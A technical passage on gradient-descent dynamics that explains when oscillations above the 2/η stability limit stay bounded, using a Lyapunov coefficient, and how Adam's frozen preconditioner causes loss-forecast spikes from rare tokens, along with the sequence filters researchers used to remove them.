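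The loss has a curvature of 40 at the minimum, but its curvature is close to 1 beyond a distance of about 0.05. At η = 0.1 the stability limit is 20, so under the quadratic approximation at the minimum, an offset triples in size at every step. An offset of 0.001 would reach 59 after ten steps. The actual weight ends up alternating between about 0.018 and −0.018. At that distance the gradient is half as large as the quadratic approximation gives, so each step takes the weight to the same distance on the other side of the minimum.

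You can recognise this failure by an oscillation that stops growing while the sharpness at its centre stays above 2/η. In the self-stabilisation that Damian and colleagues describe, the sharpness falls instead.

Whether an oscillation stops depends on higher derivatives. Gan's one-weight condition has a version for an isolated minimum with any number of weights, which uses a result that Mulayoff and Stich published in 2026. Let v be the steepest direction, a the gradient of the curvature along v, and q the fourth derivative of the loss along v, all at the minimum. The first Lyapunov coefficient is

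c₁ = (η/2) aᵀH⁻¹a − (η/6) q

If c₁ is positive, a stable oscillation between two points exists for learning rates slightly above 2/λ_max. For such learning rates, its amplitude is approximately

√((ηλ_max − 2)/c₁)

The first term in c₁ cannot be negative, because all the curvatures at this kind of isolated minimum are positive. A change in curvature in any direction therefore favours a bounded oscillation. A positive q has the opposite effect, because the loss then grows faster than a parabola along v. For the loss ½θ² + θ⁴, for example, c₁ is −4η, and no small stable oscillation exists just above the limit.

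The higher derivatives can come from the network rather than the loss function. For example, if the output is the product of two weights, x and y, the loss ½(xy − 1)² is quadratic in the output but not in the weights, and c₁ is positive at every minimum. Gan reports that fully connected networks also meet the condition.

Lowering the learning rate below 2/λ_max makes the closed form accurate again near the minimum, but it also changes the run being predicted. To predict the original run, a model has to include higher derivatives or evaluate the gradient at both ends of the oscillation, as rod flow does.

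### Sudden spikes from a frozen preconditioner

With Adam, a forecast can fail in a single step even if the quadratic is accurate. The embedding layer has one row per token, and a token missing from a batch contributes no gradient to its row. Adam's average of squared gradients for that row then shrinks with each step the token is missing. Nearly inactive neurons have the same problem.

Suppose that β₂ = 0.95 and a weight normally receives a gradient of 0.01, but then the token disappears. After 200 steps without it, Adam's divisor for the weight has fallen from 0.01 to 0.00006. When the token returns, the real optimiser first adds the new squared gradient to the average, and the weight moves by about 0.45η. With the divisor frozen at its old value, the weight moves by 17η. If the token was absent for 400 steps, the frozen version moves the weight by about 2,800η. Freezing also divides the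 curvature along that weight by the same small divisor, so the rescaled sharpness can be very large whenever the token appears.

After closely matching the actual loss for many steps, the predicted loss jumps abruptly because of a few weights. Meterez and colleagues traced the spikes in their stability tests to rare tokens and nearly dead neurons, so they filtered out the 1 per cent of sequences with the largest rescaled curvature.

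Cai and colleagues filtered by token instead. They first reduced the vocabulary from the usual 50,257 tokens to 8,192, so that fewer tokens would be rare. They then counted a token as rare at a checkpoint if it met any of these conditions:

- It had not yet appeared in training.
- It had appeared less than once per step on average.
- It had not appeared in the last 20 steps, which is about as far back as Adam's average reaches at β₂ = 0.95.

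This gave 72 tokens, and they dropped every test sequence that contained any of them. They also dropped sequences in which a fairly uncommon token occurred more than 32 times, because that much repetition gives one row too much weight in a batch. About 94 per cent of the sequences remained.

A token filter doesn't target neurons that are nearly dead for other reasons, but the curvature filter can catch both causes. Both filters change the loss that the quadratic describes, and they remove the text with the most extreme curvature. The alternative is to keep updating Adam's divisors during the forecast, which prevents the spikes without discarding any text, but the forecast then no longer has a closed form.
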